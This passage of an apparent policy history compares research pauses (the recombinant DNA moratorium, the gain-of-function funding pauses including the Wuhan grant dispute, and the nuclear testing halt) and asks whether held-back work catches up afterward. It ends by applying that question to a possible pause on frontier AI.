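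The Patent Office accepted most of the claims on the process on March 31, 1975, a month after Asilomar. This encouraged Boyer, who had been thinking about making hormones in bacteria since 1974, to start a company. He and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976. The company soon raised $100,000, which it spent on insulin work in Boyer's university laboratory. When the NIH guidelines gave scientists detailed rules two months after the founding, Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, already owned part of a business that depended on the research.

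Cohen argued in June 1976 that the patent would help with safety, since Stanford could require companies that licensed it to follow the NIH guidelines. But the patent was not issued until December 1980, a month after NIH had ended its review of nearly all experiments. Reimers had conceded in 1974 that the main safeguard was responsible conduct by scientists, not patent rights.

Companies had other reasons to comply. The Office of Technology Assessment thought they feared new legislation and lawsuits, in which a court would probably judge a careless company against the guidelines. Not all companies promised to comply, though. In 1976 a spokesman for Eli Lilly, which later became Genentech's partner on insulin, said the company would ignore the guidelines if it felt able to guarantee safety itself.

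### Release from the halt, or a useful new method?

The NIH counts do not separate the experiments that Berg's committee had asked scientists to defer from all the others, so they cannot show directly how much of the growth was delayed work and how much was the ordinary spread of a useful method. Another new method, which was not halted, gives some idea of growth without a halt.

In 1975 Georges Köhler and César Milstein described how to make monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies that all recognize the same target, by fusing antibody-producing cells with cancer cells. Nobody called for a moratorium on the technique. NIH counted 268 projects involving monoclonal antibodies in 1980, 768 in 1981 and 1,274 in 1982.

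| Years since the method was published | Recombinant DNA (published 1973) | Monoclonal antibodies (published 1975) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 546 projects | 268 projects |
| 6 | 847 | 768 |
| 7 | 1,061 | 1,274 |

Recombinant DNA and monoclonal antibodies reached a similar scale at a similar age. The comparison is loose because the two methods differ in cost and difficulty. NIH also only began using "monoclonal antibodies" as an index term in 1980, so some of the steep rise in those projects may reflect better indexing. Still, the comparison suggests that recombinant DNA research could have grown as it did without pent-up demand. Not every kind of biotechnology project multiplied in these years. There were 25 projects on immobilized enzymes, an older technique in which enzymes are fixed to a solid surface, in both 1978 and 1982.

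Looser rules may have contributed to the growth. *Private knowledge and public policy* attributes an increase in NIH and corporate funding to the relaxation of the guidelines in the early 1980s, but the yearly figures only weakly support this. NIH added 301 projects in fiscal 1979 and 339 in fiscal 1981, and both years included a major loosening of the rules. But NIH also loosened the rules in January 1980 and added only 214 projects that year. Scientists usually apply for grants many months before they receive them, so much of the 1979 increase must reflect plans they made under the old rules, perhaps in the expectation of looser ones.

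The growth in private investment is hard to attribute to NIH's containment rules, because investors had other good reasons to be enthusiastic. Genentech had made human insulin in 1978. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living microorganisms, and later that year Congress made it easier for universities to patent federally funded research. When Genentech first sold shares to the public in 1980, the price rose from $35 to $89 in twenty minutes, and about 80 new biotechnology companies started up the following year.

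The effect of the restrictions is easier to see in particular experiments than in the totals. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the 1976 guidelines prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus, a step toward a safer vaccine, and that two European groups got a head start of about a year while American laboratories waited. It found little other information on whether the rules had hurt American companies, but it mentions drug companies that had to build better containment facilities before they could start, and European companies that could use bacteria prohibited in the United States. A count of NIH grants, which kept rising, would not show the time Americans lost to competitors abroad in these cases.

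## Did the gain-of-function funding pause come too late, and what restarted after it?

Unlike the biologists who called for a halt in 1974, influenza researchers stopped only after they had finished the experiments that caused the alarm. In 2011 two groups, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, disclosed that they had made forms of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could spread between ferrets through the air. In nature, H5N1 can kill people but does not pass easily between them.

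Supporters of the work thought it would show how the virus might naturally become a pandemic strain, which could help prevent outbreaks or speed up vaccine development. Critics feared that an enhanced virus might escape from a laboratory, or that someone might use the published results to make a weapon.

In January 2012 Kawaoka, Fouchier and other leading influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day halt on experiments that might help the H5N1 virus spread between mammals. Some of the government's biosecurity advisers cited Asilomar as a model for what should come next. The halt lasted a year, ending in January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. It was voluntary and covered only those experiments, so Zielinska's *The End of Days for H5N1 Moratorium?*, written as the halt neared its end, overstates it by calling it a "ban on H5N1 research".

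The researchers were waiting partly for governments to decide how to judge such work. Late in 2012, American officials agreed on how NIH would review proposals for H5N1 experiments. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funds infectious disease research, expected scientists with other funding to restart without waiting for the policy.

Zielinska reports that gain-of-function experiments made up only 1 percent of the institute's influenza budget, so even if spending on them doubled after a halt, the total would hardly change.

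### Laboratory accidents in 2014

The government began its funding pause in October 2014, about three years after the two groups disclosed their results and 21 months after the voluntary halt ended. By then, officials had a process for reviewing H5N1 proposals, and the experiments were already public knowledge.

The new element was a series of accidents that summer in the government's own laboratories. Grens reports in *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens* that one exposed staff to anthrax, and that in another case people found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage facility. Steenhuysen (2017) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, that the accidents also involved the handling of avian flu.

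The anthrax and smallpox accidents weakened an assumption behind the case for making enhanced viruses, that well-funded laboratories with strict procedures would contain them. If such laboratories could lose track of smallpox, the chance of an escape was probably higher than people had assumed, and an escaped pandemic virus could do far more harm than anthrax, which rarely passes between people. The accidents revealed nothing new about enhanced viruses themselves, however, and the later pause did not cover anthrax or smallpox.

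So the pause came late relative to the technique. It also came too late to keep the results private, because both groups had published in 2012. In 2017, Michael Osterholm, who had sat on the government's biosecurity advisory board during the H5N1 controversy, still considered publication the main unsolved problem. He wanted rules on which findings should be public, which should go only to people who needed them, and which should be secret.

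A late pause could still lower the risk of an accident, because each further experiment with an enhanced virus is another chance for it to escape. The funding pause came before any known harm from such a virus, though critics dispute whether it was applied to all the work it should have stopped.

### What the funding pause covered

The White House and NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), announced the pause on October 17, 2014. It applied to influenza, SARS and MERS projects "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous virus. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. The pause stopped both new and continuation funding, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

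The phrase "reasonably anticipated" mattered later because it made a project's status depend on what people expected before the experiment. A virus that unexpectedly became more dangerous would therefore not necessarily put the project in breach.

Officials also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014). No other part of the policy covered research funded by companies, foundations or other governments. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that month that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had argued that the experiments were too risky, called it "really excellent news".

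The pause stopped 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, which left eight on influenza and three on MERS. Part of the difficulty was that "gain of function" describes much of ordinary virology. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* gives the example of a vaccine strain that yields more vaccine, and notes that some gains of function make a virus less dangerous to people. It also explains that scientists had to adapt the MERS virus before they could test treatments, because they had no small animal in which to study the natural virus.

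After the exemptions, the pause was about as narrow as the one Berg's committee had requested in 1974, and most influenza, SARS and MERS research continued throughout.

### Thirty-eight months to write a policy

The pause was set to last until the executive branch adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish in 2015, but they took until the end of 2017.

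| Step | Date | Months since the pause began |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause begins | October 2014 | 0 |
| Advisory board completes its recommendations | June 2016 | 20 |
| White House issues guidance to departments | January 2017 | 27 |
| HHS issues its framework and NIH lifts the pause | December 2017 | 38 |
| NIH discloses that two proposals have passed the new review | March 2019 | 53 |

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, did the main review. It commissioned a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages and a paper on ethics, and the National Academies held two public symposia. According to the ethics paper, a few projects would be clearly necessary or clearly too dangerous, but most would fall in between and be hard to judge.

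That work took 20 months. The government then spent another 18 months, nearly half of the pause, turning the board's advice into a procedure. The White House issued its guidance on January 9, 2017, eleven days before the Obama administration left office. HHS took eleven more months to produce its own six-page version.

The new framework changed which research needed special treatment. The pause had named three groups of viruses. The framework applied to any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", a germ that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent and that met two conditions:

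- it was probably highly transmissible and able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people
- it was probably highly virulent, causing serious illness or death

The framework covered more kinds of pathogen than the pause had, but it required them to be more dangerous. A flu virus that became somewhat more harmful in mice could be covered by the pause but not by the framework.

A proposal first went through NIH's normal scientific review, where reviewers could flag it but could not let the flag affect its score. If NIH wanted to fund the project, its staff checked whether the framework applied. If it did, they sent the proposal to a department-level review group before deciding whether to fund it. That group used eight criteria. Among other things, the science had to be sound, the benefits had to justify the risks, the laboratory had to be able to handle an accident, and no equally effective,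 safer method could exist.

*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota, collected reactions on the day the pause ended. Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" but saw a flaw in the criterion about safer methods. If a scientist asks whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always meet the criterion. Lipsitch thought the answer would be of little use anyway, because every strain in nature is different. The criterion would work only if reviewers could also ask whether the question was worth answering. Robert Pollack had wanted biologists to ask much the same thing in 1971.

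Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security center at Johns Hopkins, worried that the framework exempted work done for disease surveillance, even though that purpose doesn't make a dangerous strain any safer. He also wished the government had kept the moratorium until it had seen the framework working.

Inglesby's second objection is to the condition for ending the pause. The government had promised to lift the pause once it had a policy, so it could meet the condition by writing one. Nobody had to show that laboratory accidents had become rarer or that the new reviewers would reject a bad proposal. Officials had at least commissioned a serious assessment of the risks, which the scientists at Asilomar did not have when they ended their halt. Requiring proof of safety might also have kept the pause going indefinitely, because accidents are so rare that showing a decline could take many years.

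Waiting also had a downside. By the time NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, another bird flu virus, H7N9, had infected more than 1,500 people and killed about 40 percent of them, according to NPR's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017). The virus did not yet spread easily between people, and some biologists thought that altering such viruses in the laboratory was the way to learn what might make them spread more easily.

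### Two approvals in fifteen months

There is little sign of the rush of proposals in 2018 that one would expect if the pause had built up demand. In a March 2019 statement (NIH (2019)), the NIH director, Francis Collins, disclosed that the department's group had reviewed two proposals since the pause ended. The group found both acceptable and suggested changes, which NIH wrote into the awards. The statement did not name the laboratories, but they were Kawaoka's and Fouchier's, whose results had started the controversy.

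The bird flu projects therefore restarted up to fifteen months after the pause formally ended, and more than four years after it began. That delay is longer than the entire recombinant DNA moratorium.

Lifting the pause did not automatically release the held-back projects. Officials had still not decided what to do with a handful of the influenza and MERS studies on the day they lifted it, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*, which reproduces the opening of a *Science* report. Discover reported that other scientists would have to resubmit their proposals, and that the decision came too late for some because their research was out of date.

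A backlog of virology experiments shrinks even if nobody works on it, because a planned experiment loses value when other groups answer the question by safer means or when the strain it concerned stops circulating. A nuclear device that was ready in 1958, by contrast, could still be worth testing in 1961. A funding halt also damages a laboratory's capacity more than a voluntary one, since a group that loses a grant has to find other money for its staff or let them go. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said colleagues' work had been in limbo and that they had spent time justifying it. He said nobody knew whether the stalled experiments would have moved the field forward.

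During the pause, Kawaoka's group used a system without live virus, which the rules allowed, to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. When the pause ended, he said his team would propose testing its findings in the virus itself. This is a small overhang, because permitted research had prepared the team for experiments it could not yet do. But the team still had to apply, wait for a scientific review and then wait for the department's group, so it could not use those findings all at once.

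Two approvals are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The framework was narrower than the pause, so some of the eleven projects still on hold in 2017 may have resumed without the department's review. Because the reviews were confidential, outsiders could not tell how many scientists had asked informally and been discouraged, or had chosen safer projects to avoid the process. Neither number includes research that other governments or private funders paid for.

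Checking this by counting publications is hard. A search for "gain of function" finds a great deal of harmless genetics, and the term is often missing from papers on the experiments that worried people. For a useful count, someone would have to read the influenza, SARS and MERS papers from before 2012 onward, classify each experiment by the definition in the pause, and allow for the year or more between an experiment and its publication.

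The record shows that the two best-known projects resumed slowly and with added conditions, and that NIH did not rush to approve a backlog of high-risk proposals. It is unclear whether the field ever regained its earlier rate of research, partly because so few laboratories did this work that two or three grants could double or halve the rate.

### Did the pause cover the work in Wuhan?

The most bitter argument about the pause concerns research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH was funding a New York nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses pose to people, and part of the money went to the Wuhan laboratory. The main account of how NIH applied the pause to this grant is *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know. This campaign group sides with the critics, but its article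 quotes NIH emails that it obtained through a lawsuit.

In May 2016 EcoHealth reported that its partners in Wuhan had made two new SARS-related hybrid viruses the previous September, during the pause. It asked to test them and proposed similar work with MERS. NIH staff sent the plans to an informal committee of agency scientists who decided whether projects fell under the pause. The committee settled the matter by email in about a week. On July 7 NIH told EcoHealth that the work was not subject to the pause, on condition that the researchers stop and report at once if any of the new viruses grew much better than expected.

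EcoHealth's director, Peter Daszak, had argued that the pause named SARS, while these viruses were only SARS-like. He also said that the bat virus they were based on had never been shown to infect people or make them ill, and that an earlier study suggested the hybrids would be no more harmful. One committee member agreed that the hybrids were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought the MERS work had more potential to be gain-of-function research, but was satisfied with Daszak's promise to stop if necessary. Daszak and Fauci both later testified to Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition.

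Critics answer that the pause covered "SARS viruses", which they read as including close relatives. They also point out that a study published three months before Daszak's letter had concluded that this group of bat viruses could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent. Daszak cited the study in his letter but didn't mention that conclusion. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist and longtime opponent of gain-of-function research, says the committee let the work go ahead "in clear violation of the Pause".

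One of the hybrids did turn out to be far more infectious than the original virus in mice carrying human genes, and at times it exceeded the limit that NIH had set. This is evidence that the researchers broke the condition in NIH's letter, since they apparently did not stop and report at once. It is weaker evidence that the work fell under the pause, though it is often cited as proof of that. Whether the pause applied depended on what people could reasonably have anticipated in 2016, so the earlier studies matter more than this later result.

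The wording gave Daszak a real argument, particularly about viruses that were SARS-like but not SARS. But the emails suggest that the committee never properly tested it. Its members relied heavily on assurances from the person asking for permission. One asked whether the Wuhan laboratory's safety level needed approval, but the committee dropped the question after a colleague suggested it probably did not. HHS suspended the grant in 2024, citing poor oversight and the failure to report, and later barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

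None of this establishes where COVID-19 came from. Analyses have shown that the viruses in these experiments were too genetically different to have become the one that caused the pandemic, and neither a laboratory leak nor natural spread from animals has been proved. The case does show how much the pause depended on who interpreted the definition, because NIH had funded the project and also decided whether its own rules applied to it.

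### A second pause, much wider than the first

The pandemic and the argument over Wuhan led the government to rewrite its rules. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that required special review for more studies, though it was narrower than a version proposed the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

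NIH explained in January 2025 how it would apply the policy. Four months later, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement policy and suspended federal funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" work. This second moratorium differed from the first mainly in scope.

| Halt | Whom it bound | What it stopped | When it was to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Influenza researchers who agreed to it | Experiments that might help H5N1 spread between mammals | After 60 days, later extended |
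| 2014–17 | Scientists who needed US government money | Some work with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | When the government adopted a new policy |
| From May 2025 | Scientists who needed US government money | Work that might make any disease-causing agent more dangerous | When agencies had issued guidance and set up a review body |

According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), NIH defined the target in June 2025 as research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The definition did not require the agent to be able to cause a pandemic.

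The difference affected tuberculosis researchers most. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and drugs can usually cure it, so it had not been part of the earlier debate. But scientists often study how the bacterium resists drugs or the immune system, and a broad definition can cover that work. The campaign organization Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and reported that an NIH official had flagged 172 more awards, on all subjects, for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology complained that NIH had stopped experiments that laboratories had done safely for more than 40 years. By September 2026, 40 suspended projects were still waiting, about half on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

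The first pause stopped 21 projects and then released ten. The second stopped about twice as many and, at least in tuberculosis, seems to have halted a lot of research that few people had considered dangerous. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but other experts warned from the start that its wording was too vague.

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026 and prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban applies to projects that meet two conditions. A project must aim at, or carry a substantial risk of, at least one of seven outcomes, which include making a germ more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms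 hospitals.

Many harmless experiments could meet the first test, so the policy's effect depends almost entirely on how reviewers apply the second. A project that might meet the definition can receive money only after a new independent body confirms that it does not. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. ASM's strategy chief argued that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect and treat disease.

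Several provisions address weaknesses that the Wuhan case exposed. Scientists must state in writing whether their work could qualify, and their institutions must certify the applications under penalty of law. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists report no concern. A scientist who fails to recognize and report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also bars funding for research in countries the government lists as of concern. These measures rely less on applicants' assurances than NIH's committee did in 2016, but they also give scientists a strong reason to avoid research near the policy's threshold.

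Privately funded research remains mostly outside the rules, as it was in 2014. According to the policy, stopping it would take new legislation. Universities that receive federal money must now report such work to their main federal funder each year, but an institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews. The policy also generally permits purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, but it applies once someone proposes to make them.

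The halt on the most dangerous experiments is no longer a moratorium, because nobody in the government has promised that they will restart. The suspended projects, by contrast, can go forward if the independent body finds that they are not dangerous gain-of-function research, but they stay suspended until that body exists and the funding agencies have published guidance. One part of the policy gives the agencies 120 days to publish the guidance, or until November 17, 2026, and another gives them 180 days, or until January 16, 2027. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged research as paused in September 2026, sixteen months after the order.

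## Did held-back work catch up in any of the three cases?

Nuclear testing caught up after its halt, at least in the number of explosions. The figures for the two biology cases are too limited to be sure, but neither field seems to have rushed to catch up after its pause.

| Date | Nuclear testing | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared act became possible | 1954, when Castle Bravo spread heavy fallout | 1972, when joining DNA became easy | 2011 at the latest, when two groups disclosed airborne H5N1 |
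| Pause began | October 31, 1958 (US); after November 3 (Soviet Union) | July 1974 | October 2014 |
| Pause formally ended | December 31, 1959 (US); August 30, 1961 (Soviet Union) | February 1975 | December 2017 |
| Barred work first resumed | September 15, 1961 (US); September 1, 1961 (Soviet Union) | First experiment unknown; much animal-virus work not before June 1976 | Between December 2017 and March 2019 |
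| Activity regained its earlier rate | September 1961 by number of tests; April 1962 for American tests in the atmosphere | No meaningful earlier rate | Unknown |

### How many missed tests each side made up

A program can regain its old rate without catching up. Suppose a laboratory runs ten tests a year, stops for three years and then goes back to ten a year. It has lost thirty tests, and it will recover them only if it exceeds ten a year for a while. In general, if the earlier rate was *r* tests a year and the pause lasted *L* years, the missed output is *rL*. If the laboratory has completed *N* tests by the time *t* years have passed since the restart, then:

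share recovered = (*N* − *rt*) / *rL*

A share of zero means the laboratory has only matched its old rate since the restart, and 100 percent means it has made up all the held-back work. A negative share means it is still falling further behind.

From 1955 to 1957 the United States averaged 22.7 nuclear tests a year, so it missed about 65 tests during its 2.87-year halt. Between September 15, 1961, and the end of 1962 it carried out 106 tests, compared with 29 at the old rate. The 77 extra tests were 118 percent of the number it had missed.

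The Soviet Union had missed only about 29 tests, because it had tested less often before the moratorium. In the foreword to Ogle's history, Foster counts 45 Soviet explosions in the first 65 days after the restart. At that pace, the Soviet Union made up its shortfall in about six weeks.

The table below repeats the calculation with three baselines, using American counts from the U.S. Department of Energy and Soviet counts from the Arms Control Association.

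| Earlier rate taken from | Tests a year | Missed tests | Recovered by end of 1961 | By end of 1962 | By end of 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1955–57 | 22.7 | 65 | 5% | 118% | 183% |
| US, January 1955 to the halt | 37.9 | 109 | −1% | 52% | 64% |
| US, 1958 alone | 77 | 221 | −6% | 3% | −27% |
| Soviet Union, 1955–57 | 10.3 | 29 | 190% | 425% | 385% |
| Soviet Union, January 1955 to the halt | 16.9 | 48 | 111% | 241% | 189% |
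| Soviet Union, 1958 alone | 34 | 96 | 50% | 96% | 35% |

Whether the United States caught up depends on the baseline. It had made up all of its missed tests by the end of 1962 if the baseline is the 1955–57 average, but it made up almost none, and then fell behind again, if the baseline is 1958. The rush before the deadline inflated the 1958 total, while the 1955–57 average is too low because testing was already growing before anyone set a deadline. Averaging over the whole period up to the halt gives an American recovery of about half by the end of 1962, which is probably more accurate than either extreme.

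The evidence that testing caught up is stronger for the Soviet Union. Even with its 1958 total as the baseline, it had made up 96 percent of the missed tests within sixteen months. The share then fell because the country carried out no tests in 1963 and only nine in 1964.

Before the halt, the United States and the Soviet Union had in effect already carried out most of the tests they would miss. In the first ten months of 1958, the United States carried out 58 more tests than it would have at its 1955–57 rate, equal to 89 percent of the number it later missed. For the Soviet Union the figure is 87 percent. The surge in testing after the restart came on top of these extra tests.

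The formula also assumes that testing would have continued at a flat rate. The overhang objection describes a return to a rising trend, which is much harder to achieve. Soviet tests rose from 6 in 1955 to 16 in 1957, a factor of 1.63 a year. If that growth had continued, the Soviet Union would have carried out about 186 tests in 1962, but it carried out 79. The same calculation for the United States gives 135 tests in 1962, compared with an actual 96. Two years of growth are a weak basis for a forecast, and perhaps neither government would have paid for so many tests. Still, the claim that testing returned to its trend is ambiguous unless it specifies which trend.

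### What a count of tests leaves out

Much of the American recovery took place underground. *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, counts atmospheric and underground tests separately. The United States averaged about 21 atmospheric tests a year from 1955 to 1957. It later went almost three and a half years without one, until April 1962, and then carried out 39 by the end of that year. By the same formula, it made up only about a third of the atmospheric tests it had missed, and it never made up the rest because it stopped atmospheric testing for good that November. It had averaged two underground tests a year but carried out 67 by the end of 1962, about eleven times what it needed to catch up. The Soviet Union did not switch to underground testing, and all but two of its 138 tests in 1961 and 1962 were above ground.

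Measuring by energy gives a different answer again. By the end of 1961, the Soviet Union had made up its missed megatons about nine times over, according to the yields that Norris and Cochran compiled. The United States had made up roughly three-quarters of its missed megatons by the end of 1962, or perhaps one and a half times the missed amount if Wellerstein's higher estimate for the Pacific series is right. The American baseline is also fragile, because the 1956 tests supplied nearly all the energy released from 1955 to 1957.

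These totals don't measure progress in weapons. According to Norris and Cochran, 445 of the 559 Soviet tests with military purposes between 1949 and 1990 were for developing or modifying weapons. The rest included 52 to study a weapon's effects, 36 to study the physics of explosions and 25 to check what would happen in an accident. A test could also involve several devices, and the Soviet Union's 715 tests set off 969.

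The number of tests behind a new weapon also varies. Norris and Cochran's 1994 study of American testing reports that a modern warhead design needed about six tests before it entered service, while the warhead for the MX missile needed ten. The W38 entered service during the halt without any tests. Thirty extra tests could therefore mean five new warheads, or three, or a large number of safety checks. A better measure would track how much explosive power designers got from a given weight. Bethe's panel judged that the 1961 Soviet tests brought a large improvement in this measure, but no yearly figures exist for both countries.

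### Two later halts without a surge

The Soviet Union stopped testing again in 1985, when it declared another moratorium on its own. Norris and Cochran's list has no Soviet tests between July 25, 1985, and February 26, 1987. The Soviets had averaged 23.7 tests a year from 1982 to 1984, so they missed about 38. In the rest of 1987 they carried out 23 tests, three more than their old rate would have produced, which made up 8 percent of the missed tests. They tested less often in 1988, and by the end of that year they had lost that gain.

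This halt lasted nineteen months instead of thirty-four, so less work would have built up. But the United States kept testing throughout, so Soviet designers had a rival's progress to respond to. The political setting had also changed a great deal. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the two countries tried out ways of verifying each other's tests in 1988, on one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, as a step toward bringing older limits on underground tests into force.

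France also paused its testing. The Arms Control Association lists no French tests from 1992 to 1994, five in 1995 and one in 1996, after which France stopped for good. Those six tests were fewer than its average of seven a year from 1989 to 1991. A nuclear halt evidently doesn't produce a surge by itself. The Berlin crisis also contributed to the 1961 surge, as did a large stock of work that the weapons laboratories wanted to test.

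### What the measure can say about biology

The formula doesn't work for recombinant DNA because it divides by the earlier rate, *r*. The biologists best placed to put a tumor virus's genes into *E. coli* had held off even before July 1974, so *r* and the missed output are both close to zero for that experiment, and any later activity looks like an enormous recovery. Assuming a higher rate doesn't help much. If biologists had been doing ten of the deferred experiments a year, they would have missed about six in seven months, and one busy laboratory could have made those up quickly.

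Recombinant DNA was such a young field that catching up is better judged against where the research would have been without the restrictions. The comparison with monoclonal antibodies suggests that the restrictions did not delay the field as a whole by much. But some projects lost time they could not make up. For example, European groups cloned the hepatitis B virus before American laboratories did.

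Counting project-years puts bounds on how much gain-of-function research caught up. After the exemptions, eleven projects stayed on hold for 38 months, a loss of about 35 project-years. This is an upper estimate, since some grants would have ended anyway. Over the next fifteen months, up to March 2019, the eleven would have added nearly 14 more project-years if all had been running. If only the two approved bird flu projects restarted, and both did so on the first day, they contributed 2.5, and the total loss grew by about a third.

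If the other nine projects all resumed immediately because the new framework didn't apply to them, the share would be zero. Only additional projects could raise it, and nobody seems to have counted those. The held-back work therefore seems unlikely to have caught up in the first fifteen months, though a few unreported grants could change the share substantially.

### Why nuclear testers had more to release

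The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing under the same moratorium for almost the same length of time, so their restarts differed because of what each had kept ready. The Soviet Union had a site ready for large explosions, while the United States did not. Foster describes the American resumption as "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly". He was arguing for readiness, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the slow American return to the Pacific fits his description.

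The test counts leave out some American effort. In June 1962, according to Ogle, crews on Johnston Island launched a missile for a high-altitude explosion, lost track of it and destroyed the warhead in flight as a precaution. On the next attempt, the missile broke up about a minute after launch and debris fell on the island. Equipment on the outside of the missile had drawn hot exhaust gas back against its tail. This second failure looks more like an ordinary engineering mistake than a skill lost during the halt, so the moratorium shouldn't be blamed for all of the American difficulties.

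Both governments funded their weapons laboratories and kept designers on staff throughout the moratorium, and a finished design or a spare bomb casing lost little of its value in three years. The laboratories lacked only permission to test. Once leaders gave it, testers could use the stored designs and casings as fast as their crews and sites allowed.

In the recombinant DNA case, biologists built up ideas for experiments, and commercial demand soon grew too. But the riskier experiments also had to wait for disabled bacteria and better laboratories, so biologists worked through the backlog gradually, at a pace set by whichever preparation took longest.

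Much less held-back work built up among the virologists, because some of their plans became outdated and the loss of grants made it hard to keep staff. No company was waiting to sell an enhanced flu virus, and no rival state was openly racing to make one.

### A search for overhang in other technologies

The most systematic search for catch-up outside these three cases is a 2023 survey that Jeffrey Heninger wrote for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress from a database of 135 technologies, most with yearly costs and quantities, and from 21 case studies of sudden advances. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The growth also had to come from better inputs.

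The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into other work, and did not seriously resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but progress stopped again before they quite reached the old trend. Heninger adds that few people cared much about the record. In a more important field, someone might have found a way to use a jet engine sooner.

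Optical cables fit the graph better, because their capacity stalled and then jumped, but no outside authority caused the stall. It happened because one generation of cable needed three design changes at once. Heninger found no usable cost figures for alcohol, which was a promising case because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while factories everywhere improved. Americans also drank less after the ban than before it.

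He offers three explanations for finding so little. Temporary restrictions tend to last, because the coalition that passed them is still there when they come up for renewal. He cites research on close state referendums, in which about 40 percent of the resulting policies were still in force a century later, though this means that most had ended. He also thinks a ban drives away investors and then talent, and that demand for the input falls when one of its main customers has to stop. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all.

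The survey's several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than they sound, because most technologies never went through an externally imposed pause that was later lifted completely. The survey doesn't say how many did, though Heninger's examples suggest that the number was small. If there were only five or ten, finding one partial match among them would be less reassuring than finding one among hundreds.

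### Does the nuclear surge count against the survey?

Heninger does not discuss nuclear testing, but the testing pause meets several of his conditions. It had an outside cause, design work continued, and activity afterward was far above its earlier level. He accepts the quantity produced as one measure of progress, so the number of tests may be suitable evidence.

Heninger might answer as he did when readers of the survey suggested the American navy as an example. A treaty in 1922 limited battleships, and after the treaty system collapsed, the country built warships very quickly during the Second World War. Heninger decided that the tonnage figures were too unreliable to use, and he thought that the size of a fleet mostly reflects the international situation, not the state of technology. The number of nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 also largely reflected the international situation. The surge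 in testing is good evidence that held-back work can come out in a rush, but much weaker evidence that a technology returns to the curve it was on before a pause.

Heninger's explanations also fit some of the three cases better than others. Restrictions outlasted the pause in both areas of biology. Heninger uses Asilomar as an example of this, and he is right, though he was wrong about how much research the moratorium covered. But the nuclear halt had no law or agency behind it and ended in a day. Restrictions also didn't scare investors away from recombinant DNA, since Genentech raised its first money while the rules were strictest. The loss of people and funding is most visible in gain-of-function research, which had no commercial market to bring them back.

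A reader commenting on the AI Impacts survey argues that most technologies are held up by research into the technology itself, so a pause stops that research and nothing accumulates. AI's bottleneck may instead be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. If so, the rarity of overhang in other technologies is weak evidence about AI. The nuclear case gives this argument some support, because there too most of the preparation took place outside the paused step.

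### Chips, training methods and people

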